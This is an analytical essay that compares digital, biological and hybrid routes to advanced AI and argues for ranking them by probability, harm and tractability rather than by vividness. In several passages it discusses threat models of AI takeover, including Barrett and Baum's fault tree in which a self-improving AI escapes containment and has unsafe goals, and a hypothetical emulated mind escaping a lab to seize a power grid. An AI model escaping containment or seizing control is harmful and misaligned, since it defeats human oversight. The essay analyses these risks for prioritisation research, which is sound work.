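# Which Routes to Advanced AI Deserve Most Attention: Comparing Digital, Biological and Hybrid Risks

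## The routes to advanced AI and what a risk profile contains

Advanced AI is a built or modified system that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. A route is a distinct technical way of reaching it. Most of the effort goes into one route, trained models, which are the kind of software behind chatbots and AI agents, but people have proposed others. Engineers could copy a human brain into a computer, or borrow its principles without copying it. Biologists could grow networks of living neurons, or raise human intelligence. A brain and a machine could also share the cognitive work.

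The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up the best-known list of routes in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His list covers routes to an intellect that far outperforms humans in nearly every domain, which is a higher bar than advanced AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, from an online group that worked through the book, lists his five paths: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organizations. Bostrom thought that having several paths made it more likely that humanity would reach superintelligence by at least one of them. A commenter on the group's next installment, *SRG 4*, objected that the paths are few and depend on one another. If that is right, the number of paths adds less confidence than it seems to.

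Grouping the routes by where the thinking takes place is simpler. A digital route runs entirely on computer chips, so it includes Bostrom's artificial intelligence and whole brain emulation. A biological route runs in living tissue and includes his biological cognition, as well as neurons in a dish, which he does not list separately among his five routes. In a hybrid route, living neurons and a digital model share the cognitive work in one working loop. A brain-computer interface is hybrid if its software does part of the thinking, but biological if it only carries signals. Networks and organizations don't need a separate heading because they can be classified by their members, so a million cooperating AI agents are digital and a better-run human institution is biological.

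Discussion has since narrowed toward digital routes. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors mostly work at Google DeepMind, describes four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence, all digital: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large collectives of AI agents, and AI that improves AI. The paper assumes that a human-level machine already exists, so its question is narrower than Bostrom's.

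### What each route involves

A trained model is a program that gets its abilities from a very large set of numbers adjusted to fit data, whereas older software relied on rules that programmers wrote. Developers of current systems first train a large base model on text and other material, then train it further to behave in particular ways, and often let it use extra computation on hard questions.

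Brain-inspired AI borrows design principles from the brain without copying any individual brain. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom gave examples of known principles: the brain is a neural network, it learns by reinforcement, and it handles perception in a hierarchy. He suggested that a few more such principles might let somebody build a working "neuromorphic AI" without getting the biological details right.

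The word "neuromorphic" has at least two other uses. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) applies it to chips that imitate the brain's electrical spikes. The parts of such a chip switch on only when a signal reaches them, which saves power. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses "neuromorphic AI" to mean partial brain emulation, or software that reproduces some of a brain's working parts or algorithms without the whole mind. Partial emulation differs from brain-inspired AI because the programmer reconstructs a particular circuit and runs it, rather than taking a general idea from neuroscience.

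A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to think and learn as that brain would. Building one takes three steps: scanning, translation and simulation. In Bostrom's description of scanning, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and pass the slices under an array of microscopes. Translation turns the images into a map of the brain's connections and adds models of how each type of neuron behaves. Simulation runs the result on a large enough computer.

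*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by carrying out the same internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory trace or report that there is none. The report calls a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the original.

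Cultured neural tissue consists of living neurons grown in the laboratory, usually from stem cells. The cells may form a flat layer or an organoid, a small three-dimensional tissue. Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues (2023), in *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, explain how a closed loop can connect such tissue to a real or simulated environment. Electrodes record the tissue's activity, a computer applies that activity to the environment, and the electrodes then stimulate the tissue with signals about what changed. In some experiments, the neurons have adapted their activity to this loop in real time. Biological routes also include engineered organisms, such as an animal with an altered nervous system.

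Enhanced human minds are the remaining biological route. Better nutrition gives modest gains. Bostrom also considered genetic methods, including "iterated embryo selection", which packs many rounds of selection into a single generation, and removing the slightly harmful mutations that every human genome carries. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) covers grafting brain tissue grown from stem cells into a living brain, either to replace a part or to add one.

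Hybrids take several forms. Patel and colleagues imagine AI programs that interpret a neural culture's signals and adjust its stimulation, so that the program and tissue learn together. Another form would be an implant that runs a model as part of a person's thinking.

Researchers in these fields do not agree on names. *First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community*, by the group that coined "organoid intelligence", defines the term as an interface between living tissue and computer technology. *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces* describes the same field's aim as "hybrid intelligence", and Patel and colleagues classify it under synthetic biological intelligence. This confusion led Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems*, to call for researchers to settle on common terms.

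### Material, design and values

Much of the confusion about these routes comes from using one word for three separate facts about a system: the material it runs on, its design, and the source of its values. "Biological", for example, can refer to any of them.

What a system is made of matters most for how fast it can grow and whether anyone can contain it. Genewein and colleagues list the advantages digital minds get from running on chips. More computing power speeds up their thinking and enlarges their working memory, and they can move to a better computer. Operators can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned, and identical copies can pool what each one learns. Once a program has mastered a job, operators can therefore run a thousand equally skilled copies as soon as they have enough machines. No known method can copy a living brain this way. Operators can also pause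 a program or restore an earlier version, which helps them control it as long as they hold all the copies. Chips also have drawbacks, and Genewein and colleagues note that analog computation could in principle use less energy.

An AI's design affects how well people can understand and predict it. Bostrom preferred systems worked out from mathematical first principles to systems that borrow from the brain, and he compared the borrowing to a student copying a classmate's exam answers, who may pass without understanding the subject. He had the same worry about brute-force methods, which use huge amounts of computation to search for a design that works. If engineers take only a few insights from the brain, the resulting AI might also be very unlike a person, according to the reading group's summary.

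Whether a powerful system does harm depends partly on its values, meaning what it tries to bring about. A trained model gets its values from its training data and the behavior that developers reward, and alignment is the work of making it reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. An emulation gets its values from the person it copies. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) treat the choice of the first person to upload as a safety question because they expect the copy to develop quickly toward superintelligence. Yampolskiy (2015) argues in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* that an unvetted upload would probably keep human greed and envy and have far more power to act on them. He has the same concern about people who amplify their intelligence with computer components.

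An AI can resemble the human brain in design without having human values, so knowing only that a system is "brain-like" is not enough to know its values. Barrett and Baum give the case of an AI that follows human patterns of thought but lacks human motivations, and they suggest that this difference could make safe goals harder to achieve.

The fault tree in Barrett and Baum's paper, a diagram of the conditions that must combine to produce a disaster, shows why these distinctions matter. In this model, catastrophe requires six conditions at once. Three give an AI overwhelming power: superintelligence through self-improvement is possible, somebody builds an AI able to start the process, and containment fails. The other three make that power dangerous: human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail, the AI does not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it. An AI's material mainly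 affects containment, while the source of its values mainly affects its goals. Its design affects whether the people working on either problem understand the AI. The model covers only an AI that improves itself and seizes control, so it leaves out slower harms, and it assigns no probabilities to the conditions.

### Hard cases

The table applies the three distinctions to systems that are easy to misfile.

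| System | Material | Design | Source of values | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained language model | Chips | Learned from data | Training data and developers' choices | Digital |
| Whole brain emulation | Chips | Copy of one brain | The person scanned | Digital |
| Neurons in a dish, with electrodes that only carry signals | Living tissue | Grown neural network | Experimenters' feedback, if "values" applies at all | Biological |
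| Neurons in a dish, with an AI model that does part of the task | Both | Mixed | Feedback and the model's training | Hybrid |
| Person using a chatbot | Two separate systems | One of each | The person; the chatbot's training | Digital, for the chatbot |

An emulation has a biological design and gets its values from a human, but it belongs with the digital routes because anyone who holds the file can copy it and run it faster. How closely its values match the original person's depends on how accurately it reproduces the brain. Bostrom expected the technology to produce a "distorted human-ish mind" before it was good enough to preserve someone's beliefs and personality.

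Neurons in a dish are harder to classify. Such a system is a hybrid when its digital side does part of the cognitive work. A computer that only relays signals to and from the neurons does none of it, so it does not make the system a hybrid, even though Kagan and colleagues define synthetic biological intelligence as a deliberate combination of biological and silicon materials. Some systems fall in between, such as the brain organoid that Cai and colleagues used for speech recognition in 2023. In their method, called reservoir computing, the tissue transforms the incoming signals and a simple trained program reads the answer from the tissue's activity, so the program does a small part of the work.

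In a hybrid, the activity of one part feeds directly into the other while the thinking is still going on. A person using a chatbot is not a hybrid in this sense, even though living neurons and a digital model are both working on the problem. The two exchange finished messages, each can work without the other, and the person can read an answer and ignore it. Counting such pairs as hybrids would already put hundreds of millions in the category and make it useless. In the comments on *SRG 4*, one reader discussed a similar case, arguing that a team of humans with better and better AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The reply seems right about risk, since a chatbot that became dangerous would be dangerous in the way a trained model is.

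The most confusing usage comes from an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Biological superintelligence*. The post applies the term to any superhuman intelligence whose functional architecture closely resembles the human brain, explicitly including non-organic ones. Uploads and brain-like software therefore count as biological, alongside implants and genetically engineered brains. This is consistent as a statement about design, but the post also claims that such minds avoid the problems of alignment and control entirely. Resemblance in design cannot support that claim, because an upload on a server can be copied and sped up like any other program, and coarse brain-like software may have no human motivations.

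### The six parts of a risk profile

A risk profile describes a route to advanced AI under six headings. Keeping the headings separate lets readers argue about priorities based on a route's plausibility and tractability rather than on how vivid it seems.

One part of a risk profile is the chance that the route will produce advanced AI first. Experts have disagreed sharply about this. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey, from 2014 or earlier, in which none of the respondents among the most-cited AI researchers picked whole brain emulation as a likely contributor to human-level AI, while 46% of those from conferences on artificial general intelligence did.

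The chance of catastrophe if a route comes first is a separate, conditional probability. For instance, a brain-like AI without human motivations might be unlikely to come first but still be very dangerous if it did. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the route's contribution to total risk. With invented figures, a route with a 2% chance of coming first and a 50% chance of catastrophe contributes one percentage point, while a route with a 90% chance of coming first and a 10% chance of catastrophe contributes nine. Adding up these contributions leaves out harm from routes that arrive later.

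Speed is the time between the first signs of dangerous ability and the point when people can no longer respond. Copying a trained model to new machines can take minutes, whereas a child born from embryo selection takes about two decades to grow up.

Warning signs are observations that would let outsiders see that a route is close to succeeding. Scanning resolution and simulation speed are fairly clear warning signs for emulation, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), while tests of AI ability are more ambiguous.

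Means of control are the ways people could prevent, contain or correct a dangerous system, from restrictions on research to limits built into the machine. Barrett and Baum suggest that review boards might work better for brain-based AI, which could require large dedicated projects, than for an AI that emerged from existing networks such as the internet.

The last part is the system's moral status, meaning whether it can be harmed or wronged. If it can, then switching it off, copying it or experimenting on it needs a justification. Kagan and colleagues raise this question about neurons in a dish, since nobody yet knows whether such tissue could become conscious.

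## The argument for following plausibility and tractability rather than salience

Salience is how readily a scenario comes to mind, whatever its probability. A route to advanced AI can become salient because a film featured it, because a laboratory released a striking photograph, or because millions of people already use an early version of it. Of these, only the wide use tells anyone much about risk. The argument against letting salience decide runs as follows:

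1. Attention is scarce. Researchers, funders and governments who spend time on one route have less for the others.
2. The value of attention to a route depends on how likely the route is, how much harm it could do, and how much of that harm effort can prevent.
3. Salience tracks these things poorly.
4. Therefore, salience should not set priorities.

The conclusion also holds only if there is a better guide than salience. If careful estimates of plausibility were as unreliable as gut impressions, switching to them would gain nothing.

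The premise that attention is scarce is the least controversial, though it has exceptions. Some work covers several routes at once. For example, a method for keeping software inside a secure server would help contain an emulation as well as a trained model. People drawn to the field by one danger can also move to another later. Still, most people can work on only one or two problems at a time, so someone has to choose which routes get their attention.

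### How vivid stories distort judgments of probability

The classic evidence that salience misleads comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Their 1973 paper, *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut which Tversky and Kahneman named the availability heuristic. In one study they asked 152 people whether the letters K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words that begin with a given letter are easier to think of. As a result, 105 participants chose first place for most of the letters, and the median estimate for each letter was that it came first twice as often.

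Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge the probability of unique events such as wars, which have no frequency to count, by imagining a story that leads to the event. A compelling story makes the event seem probable and makes it harder to imagine stories that end differently. Their example was a film about an accidental nuclear war, which can make such a war seem more likely to viewers. This part of the paper was conjecture, and the letter study supports it only indirectly.

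Some routes to advanced AI are easier to tell stories about than others. A brain in a dish makes a better picture than a file of numbers on a server. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) describes a pressure on writers and filmmakers to give AI a body, such as a robot or a cyborg, which can distract audiences from algorithms and computer networks. Avin also notes that fiction has to entertain, and that popular stories can draw attention away from more nuanced ones. He borrows the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "half pipe of doom" for discussions of technology that consider only utopian and dystopian extremes.

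Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, directly tested how a detailed story affects judgments of probability. They described a woman named Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second option. This mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, breaks the basic rule of probability that two things together cannot be more likely than either one alone.

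Forecasts show the same pattern. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The geometric mean of their estimates was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and their mean was 0.47%, more than three times as high. Students likewise estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned over 1,000 people, and a 3.1% chance of a California earthquake that caused such a flood.

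The same thing could easily happen with AI. A story in which the emulated mind of a ruthless financier escapes from a laboratory and seizes a power grid may seem likelier than the general claim that an emulation causes a catastrophe, because the details make it easier to picture. But the story is only one way an emulation could cause a catastrophe, and each added detail makes it less likely.

Different people answered the two versions of the forecasting questions in these experiments, so the results do not show which estimate was wrong. Perhaps the analysts who read about Poland remembered a cause that the others had overlooked, and the estimate for the broader event was too low. For AI, this would mean that people give too little weight to broad classes of failure that nobody has turned into a story. Tversky and Kahneman also argued that judging by scenarios favors an outcome that follows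 from a chain of likely steps over an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways.

How many people make the error also depends on how researchers ask the question. When students chose which statement about Linda to bet on, 56% made the mistake. When graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated each statement on a scale, 36% did. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer challenged this line of research in the 1990s, including in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, and Collins reviews the claims on each side in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. The experiments are good evidence that detail can raise an estimate when it should lower it, but they do not measure how far salience distorts views about AI.

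### Estimating the value of effort

Researchers can compare problems by estimating separately each factor that makes effort valuable, rather than relying on impressions. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, uses three factors. Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the problem. Solvability, or tractability, is the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already gets. Multiplying the three gives the good that one extra person or dollar would do.

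For routes to advanced AI, a similar formula is

**V = p × c × t**

where p is the chance that the route comes first, c is the chance of catastrophe if it does, and t is the share of that risk that one more unit of effort would remove. V is then the fall in the total probability of catastrophe from that unit of effort.

The product p × c corresponds to scale. The factor t combines solvability with neglectedness, because one more researcher makes a bigger proportional difference in a field of ten than in a field of ten thousand. Anyone who estimates t directly and then adds a bonus for neglected routes therefore counts neglectedness twice.

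Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses much the same reasoning to decide when to spend resources on making AI go better. It weighs each possible date for advanced AI by its probability and its leverage, meaning the impact a given strategy would have if advanced AI arrived then. Leverage corresponds to the product c × t in V.

The figures in this example are illustrative, and finding realistic values of p is a separate task.

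| Route | p | c | t | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained models (a digital route) | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.000095 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0000025 |

The next unit of effort is worth 38 times as much on trained models as on emulation. Emulation is five times as tractable here, but trained models are 95 times as likely to come first and twice as likely to cause a catastrophe if they do.

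V describes an average worker, so the claim that value depends only on likelihood, harm and what effort can change may not hold for a particular person. 80,000 Hours adds personal fit as a factor because the best people in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median person. A gifted neuroscientist who would be mediocre at machine learning might therefore do more good by working on emulation, even if the figures in the table were exactly right.

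### Why priority does not mean exclusive attention

V covers only the next unit of effort. Later units usually achieve less, because people take the best opportunities first. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* explains why returns in a field often grow with the logarithm of the resources invested. Suppose a field has many separate problems, with about equal numbers needing around 10, 100 and 1,000 units of work, and the harder problems bring no greater benefit on average. Each harder group then takes ten times as much work as the one before and yields about the same total benefit, so every doubling of resources brings a similar gain.

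Cotton-Barratt found that returns to research are roughly logarithmic whether researchers know exactly which problems to choose or know nothing and work on all of them in parallel. Working in parallel makes returns fall somewhat more slowly. In his example of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of work reduced the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4, compared with a factor of 2 under logarithmic returns. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) found support for the general pattern in several sources, including data on drug approvals and the history of research.

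Suppose returns to effort are logarithmic, so that x units of effort on a route reduce total risk by p × c × k × log x, where k measures how easily effort reduces that route's risk. The next unit is then worth p × c × k / x, so t equals k / x and falls as effort accumulates. The best division of effort makes the next unit equally valuable on every route, since otherwise moving a unit to a route where it is worth more would reduce total risk further. If k is the same for every route, the best division is proportional to p × c.

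In the example, p × c is 0.095 for trained models and 0.0005 for emulation, so the best shares of effort are about 99.5% and 0.5%. Out of 1,000 researchers, about five would work on emulation. The next researcher should choose emulation only if trained models already have more than 190 times as many people working on them. If reducing emulation's risk were five times easier at the same level of effort, its share would rise to about 2.6%.

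Some grantmakers reason the same way. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, used the principle of equal marginal returns in its work on global health and wellbeing.

The shares, and so the case for spreading effort across both routes, depend heavily on how quickly returns fall. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Open Philanthropy treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it used a gentler curve for GiveWell, which recommends charities. On a logarithmic curve, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to spending; on the gentler curve, it is inversely proportional to spending raised to the power of 0.375. Applied to the two routes, the gentler curve would put over a million units of effort into trained models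 for every one in emulation. The GiveWell figure is based on charity spending, however, and does not estimate returns to research on AI risk.

The logarithmic model also exaggerates the value of starting work on a route that nobody studies, because under its formula the first bit of effort is almost infinitely valuable. Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can break down near the beginning or end of work in a field. He also excludes fields in which one discovery matters far more than the rest. Alignment could be such a field if a single method solved most of the problem.

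A better reason to do some early work on an unlikely route is that it produces information. 80,000 Hours points out that a problem nobody has worked on could easily turn out to be more solvable than people think. A few researchers working on a route such as emulation could watch for warning signs and plan what a larger program would do if p rose.

All of this concerns routes as dangers, but people also study some routes as possible protection against others, and that work needs its own calculation. *60+ Possible Futures*, a list of scenarios for human-level AI, includes one in which people artificially raise their own intelligence and then find a way to stop anyone from ever building such an AI. Someone who funds intelligence enhancement for this reason wants it to arrive sooner, while someone who sees it as a danger might want to slow it down.

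The value of developing a technology as a safeguard depends on how much the work raises the chance that the technology arrives in time, and on how much total risk would then fall after counting any danger the technology adds. A low p weakens the case for this work but does not settle it, because a modest boost to researchers' abilities could help even if it fell far short of advanced AI. The claim that emulation deserves 0.5% of the effort to prevent catastrophe therefore does not determine how much to spend on developing it as a safeguard. That also depends on how emulation would change the risk from other routes.

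### Agency without high intelligence

Some writers think superintelligence itself gets too much attention. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, argues that machines with strong agency and little intelligence are a more plausible threat than an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines until they far exceed human intelligence. He calls this explosion "logically possible but biologically implausible".

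Hossaini defines agency as the capacity to make independent, self-interested decisions. He argues that intelligence does not provide agency, because being good at solving problems gives a machine no reason to act for itself. He looks for the source of agency in biology. A living cell takes energy from its surroundings and uses it to maintain and reproduce itself, so its first goal is its own survival, whereas a software agent works toward goals that somebody else sets. Hossaini also contrasts bacteria, which process energy and actively change their environment, with viruses, which are inert outside a living cell.

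Evolution produced agency long before it produced much intelligence, and Hossaini thinks machines could follow the same order. He cites research on bees, which can solve counting tasks through particular flight movements without any concept of number, and on a slime mold that solved a hard mathematical problem by changing shape in response to light. He also describes a crude robot from 1998 whose simple neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. He argues that if a machine like that could produce its own replacements, it could do widespread harm, as zebra mussels and other invasive species do.

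Hossaini's paper uses living systems as its model and treats digital machines as the danger. He calls the machines he fears "biodigital agents", meaning machines that behave like organisms. Despite the name, they need not contain living tissue. He does not discuss brain emulation, organoids or enhanced human minds. His argument therefore gives no reason to shift attention from digital routes to biological or hybrid ones, and mainly concerns which digital systems people should worry about.

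Hossaini's case for greater plausibility is weaker than his case that agency and intelligence are distinct. He offers no probabilities for either threat. The bees and the slime mold reproduce because they are alive, and the robot does not reproduce, so his examples don't show a machine reproducing, which is the step that would make it invasive. He also says that researchers lack a framework for evaluating whether machines could evolve in this way. Engineering doesn't have to follow evolution's order either. Developers first built language models with broad abilities and then turned them into agents, so today's agents combine some independence with considerable intelligence.

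Software is the most likely exception, because it is easy to copy. Computer viruses already spread by themselves, although Hossaini notes that, as far as anyone knows, they do not mutate spontaneously. *Future Threats* (De Angelis, Hossaini and colleagues, 2019) had already discussed the general question of whether the danger from machines lies in agency rather than intelligence. Biologists and AI scholars have since warned in a scientific journal about "Evolvable AI". In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry gives the short answer "nothing much" and disputes their warning.

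Hossaini's case is stronger on tractability. He proposes engineering standards that would limit machines' ability to take energy directly from their environment, along with energy audits of digital networks and containment methods from epidemiology. Engineers can measure energy use, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a machine has good values. However, a standard on energy harvesting would do little about a program that runs on electricity its host has already paid for.

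The formula p × c × t would also exclude self-reproducing machines of this kind, since they would not be advanced AI. It can rank routes to advanced AI, but someone dividing effort across all dangers from technology would need to consider weaker systems too.

### Objections and replies

Salience is sometimes good evidence. Tversky and Kahneman described availability as a valid clue, because frequent events are generally easier to recall than rare ones. Trained models come to mind easily because they exist and keep improving, which is an excellent reason to worry about them. But that evidence belongs in the estimate of p, and giving extra weight to salience afterward would count it twice. Salience can also make people worry too little. Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 paper quotes Robert Kates's study of flood plain managers, who seemed to treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they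 should prepare for. A route that has never caused an accident could escape attention for the same reason.

Another worry is that considering tractability draws people to easy problems and away from important ones. But the formula multiplies t by p × c, so an easy problem can still score low. In the example, emulation loses despite being five times more tractable. Nor does t rule out long shots, since 80,000 Hours scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction. The objection does apply to the way people estimate t. Work with visible results may look more effective than it is, because a laboratory can count the flaws it has fixed in a model but not the disasters it has prevented. Supporters of a route could also compare one narrow, promising part of it with the whole of another route. 80,000 Hours gives the example of malaria, which looks more pressing than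 global health as a whole because it is an unusually promising part of it.

Improbable routes might also carry extreme stakes. If every catastrophe is equally bad, this has a limited effect because c cannot exceed 1. Even if emulation were certain to end in catastrophe, V in the example would rise only to 0.00005, about half the figure for trained models. But catastrophes may differ in severity. Some people would consider a future with vast numbers of suffering digital minds worse than human extinction. The formula would then need another factor for how bad the outcome is. In the example, an emulation catastrophe would have to be more than 38 times worse to change the order.

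A severity factor has no obvious upper limit, because a storyteller can always add more victims. If the stakes grow faster than the probability shrinks, the most extravagant scenario ranks highest. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging. Including severity is reasonable only with evidence that the route makes the worse outcome more likely.

Deep uncertainty is the most serious problem, because it casts doubt on the assumption that there is a better guide than salience. Avin writes that experts' predictions about AI tend to be poor, partly because experts are biased and partly because trends do not continue smoothly. Surveys do not remove the problem, since all the respondents could be wrong in the same way. 80,000 Hours warns that different assumptions can greatly change the results of its method.

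A ranking can stay the same despite a lot of uncertainty, though. With c and t as in the example, emulation ranks above trained models only if its chance of coming first is more than 0.4 times theirs. If the two chances still add up to 96%, emulation's would have to exceed about 27%. Forecasters who cannot tell whether the true figure is 1% or 5% may still be confident that it is below 27%.

Errors in several numbers at once are a bigger problem. If p, c and t for emulation were each too low by a factor of 3.4 relative to trained models, the 38-fold gap would disappear. 80,000 Hours uses a scale on which two points mean a tenfold difference, and it is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap is at least four points, or a factor of 100. A factor of 38 is about 3.2 points, so by that standard the example is suggestive at best. Still, comparing routes by the same kind of harm should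 be more reliable than comparing, say, education with climate change.

Rough numbers still have an advantage over a vivid impression, because critics can dispute them one at a time. Someone who thinks emulation is closer than others believe can argue for a higher p and see whether the ranking changes. Tversky and Kahneman made a similar case in 1973. They wrote that nobody can know the true probability of a unique event, but psychologists may be able to tell whether a given way of judging it makes the estimate too high or too low.

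Vivid scenarios can help with planning. Tversky and Kahneman accepted in 1983 that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but objected to using them as the main tool for judging probability. Avin considers workshops and role-plays among the most promising ways to explore AI's future, and his work on them led to *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise about AI.

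Planners are less likely to fix on one story if they use several. A reader of *60+ Possible Futures* recommended the list as an exercise for people who are nearly certain of a single outcome. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* gives policymakers five scenarios with two endings each, so they can test whether a policy would hold up in different conditions. In "Plateau", for example, AI progress levels off by late 2026. Even a government that thought this unlikely could use the scenario to find out which of its plans depend on rapid progress. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and how many organizations control it, but neither variable distinguishes between routes to advanced AI, so a government worried about emulation would have to write its own scenarios.

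## How the likelihood of each route is estimated

In the formula V = p × c × t, p is the chance that a route produces advanced AI before any other route does. Advanced AI can arrive for the first time only once, so forecasters have no past cases to count. Instead, they break a route into the steps it needs, ask experts, or extend past trends.

### Fault trees

Engineers use fault trees to study risks in systems such as nuclear power plants. The event they fear goes at the top, and each layer shows what could cause the layer above it. All the conditions under an "and" node must hold, while any one condition under an "or" node is enough.

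The top event in Barrett and Baum's 2016 tree is a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, which requires the six conditions described earlier. The routes appear under one of these conditions, the creation of a "seed AI" that can improve itself repeatedly. This condition is an "or" node with three branches: AI of novel design, whole brain emulation, and anything else. Novel design divides into general AI that roughly matches humans in all respects, specialist AI that is weak at most things but very good at programming and AI research, partial brain emulation, and any other novel design. A trained model could fit either the general or the specialist branch.

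In the tree, whole brain emulation is an "and" node because it needs scanning, translation and simulation. The tree has no branch for living tissue. It includes human enhancement only as a safety measure that might help people keep up with an AI that improves slowly.

Barrett and Baum left out probabilities because they considered many of them highly uncertain. Anyone who wants to add them needs a rule for each kind of node. At an "and" node, the probabilities multiply, and each must take the earlier steps into account:

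**P(emulation) = P(scanning) × P(translation, given scanning) × P(simulation, given both)**

If the three steps are independent, success at one doesn't change the probability of success at the others, so the probability that all three succeed is the product of their individual probabilities. For an "or" node with independent branches, the probability that at least one branch succeeds is one minus the probability that they all fail.

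Suppose, using invented numbers, that over the next 30 years the three steps in emulation have these chances of success: 30% for scanning, 20% for translation and 50% for simulation. If the steps are independent, emulation has a 3% chance. If trained models have a 60% chance of becoming advanced AI in the same period, and the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.4 × 0.97), or 61.2%.

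But the steps are unlikely to be independent. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap, noted that some of the necessary technologies develop in clusters. Better microscopes, for example, make image processing more useful, and the reverse. Advanced AI could also speed up all three steps at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance that trained models become advanced AI early enough to take over most research on emulation:

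| Step | AI takes over the research (20%) | AI does not (80%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | 90% | 15% | 30% |
| Translation | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| Simulation | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| All three | 64.8% | 0.3% | 13.2% |

Each step has the same overall chance as before, but the chance that all three happen has risen from 3% to 13.2%. When one cause affects every part of an "and" node, treating the parts as independent makes the estimate for that node too low.

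At the "or" node, assuming independence causes the opposite error. Almost all of emulation's successes now happen after trained models have succeeded, so the emulation branch adds at most 0.24 percentage points to the chance of getting advanced AI at all, compared with 1.2 points under independence. The chance that emulation comes first is also at most 0.24%. In this example, assuming independence understates the chance that emulation arrives by a factor of over four, but overstates the chance that it arrives before trained models by a factor of at least five. A different shared cause, such as an early government crash program to emulate a brain, could raise both chances.

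The estimate also depends on how finely the forecaster divides a route into steps. Sandberg and Bostrom list 20 capabilities needed for brain emulation, grouped under scanning, translation and simulation. Three independent steps with a 90% chance each give a 73% chance of overall success, while 20 such steps give 12%. Barrett and Baum do not divide general AI into required steps, so a careless reader could mistake emulation's better-understood requirements for greater difficulty.

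Sometimes even the type of node is uncertain. In the part of the tree about giving an AI safe goals, Barrett and Baum marked two nodes "AND/OR?" because nobody knows whether one safety measure would be enough or several must work together. If four independent measures each have a 50% chance of failing, the chance that the whole effort fails is about 6% when any one measure is enough and about 94% when all four are necessary. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the node its own probability, but in a case like this the result depends mostly on the probabilities chosen.

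### Expert surveys

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers, professional forecasters and specialists in digital minds. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told respondents to consider only those that could be benefited or harmed about as much as a typical human. One question asked which kinds of computer system could have subjective experience in principle. Another asked which kind would be the first digital mind. The median answers were:

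| Type of system | Possible in principle | First digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 70% | 50% |
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Other, such as neuromorphic or quantum | 85% | 10% |
| None ever | Not an option | 20% |

Each person's answers about the first digital mind had to add up to 100%, but the medians do not have to.

Brain simulation ranks highest on what is possible in principle, but far behind machine learning on which is likely to come first. The rankings can differ because the question about possibility covers anything a system of that type could ever do, however long it takes to build. Many respondents linked experience to the way a brain functions, so a program that reproduces those functions seemed a strong candidate. A language model resembles a brain much less, and some respondents doubted that machine learning could have the right kind of internal feedback.

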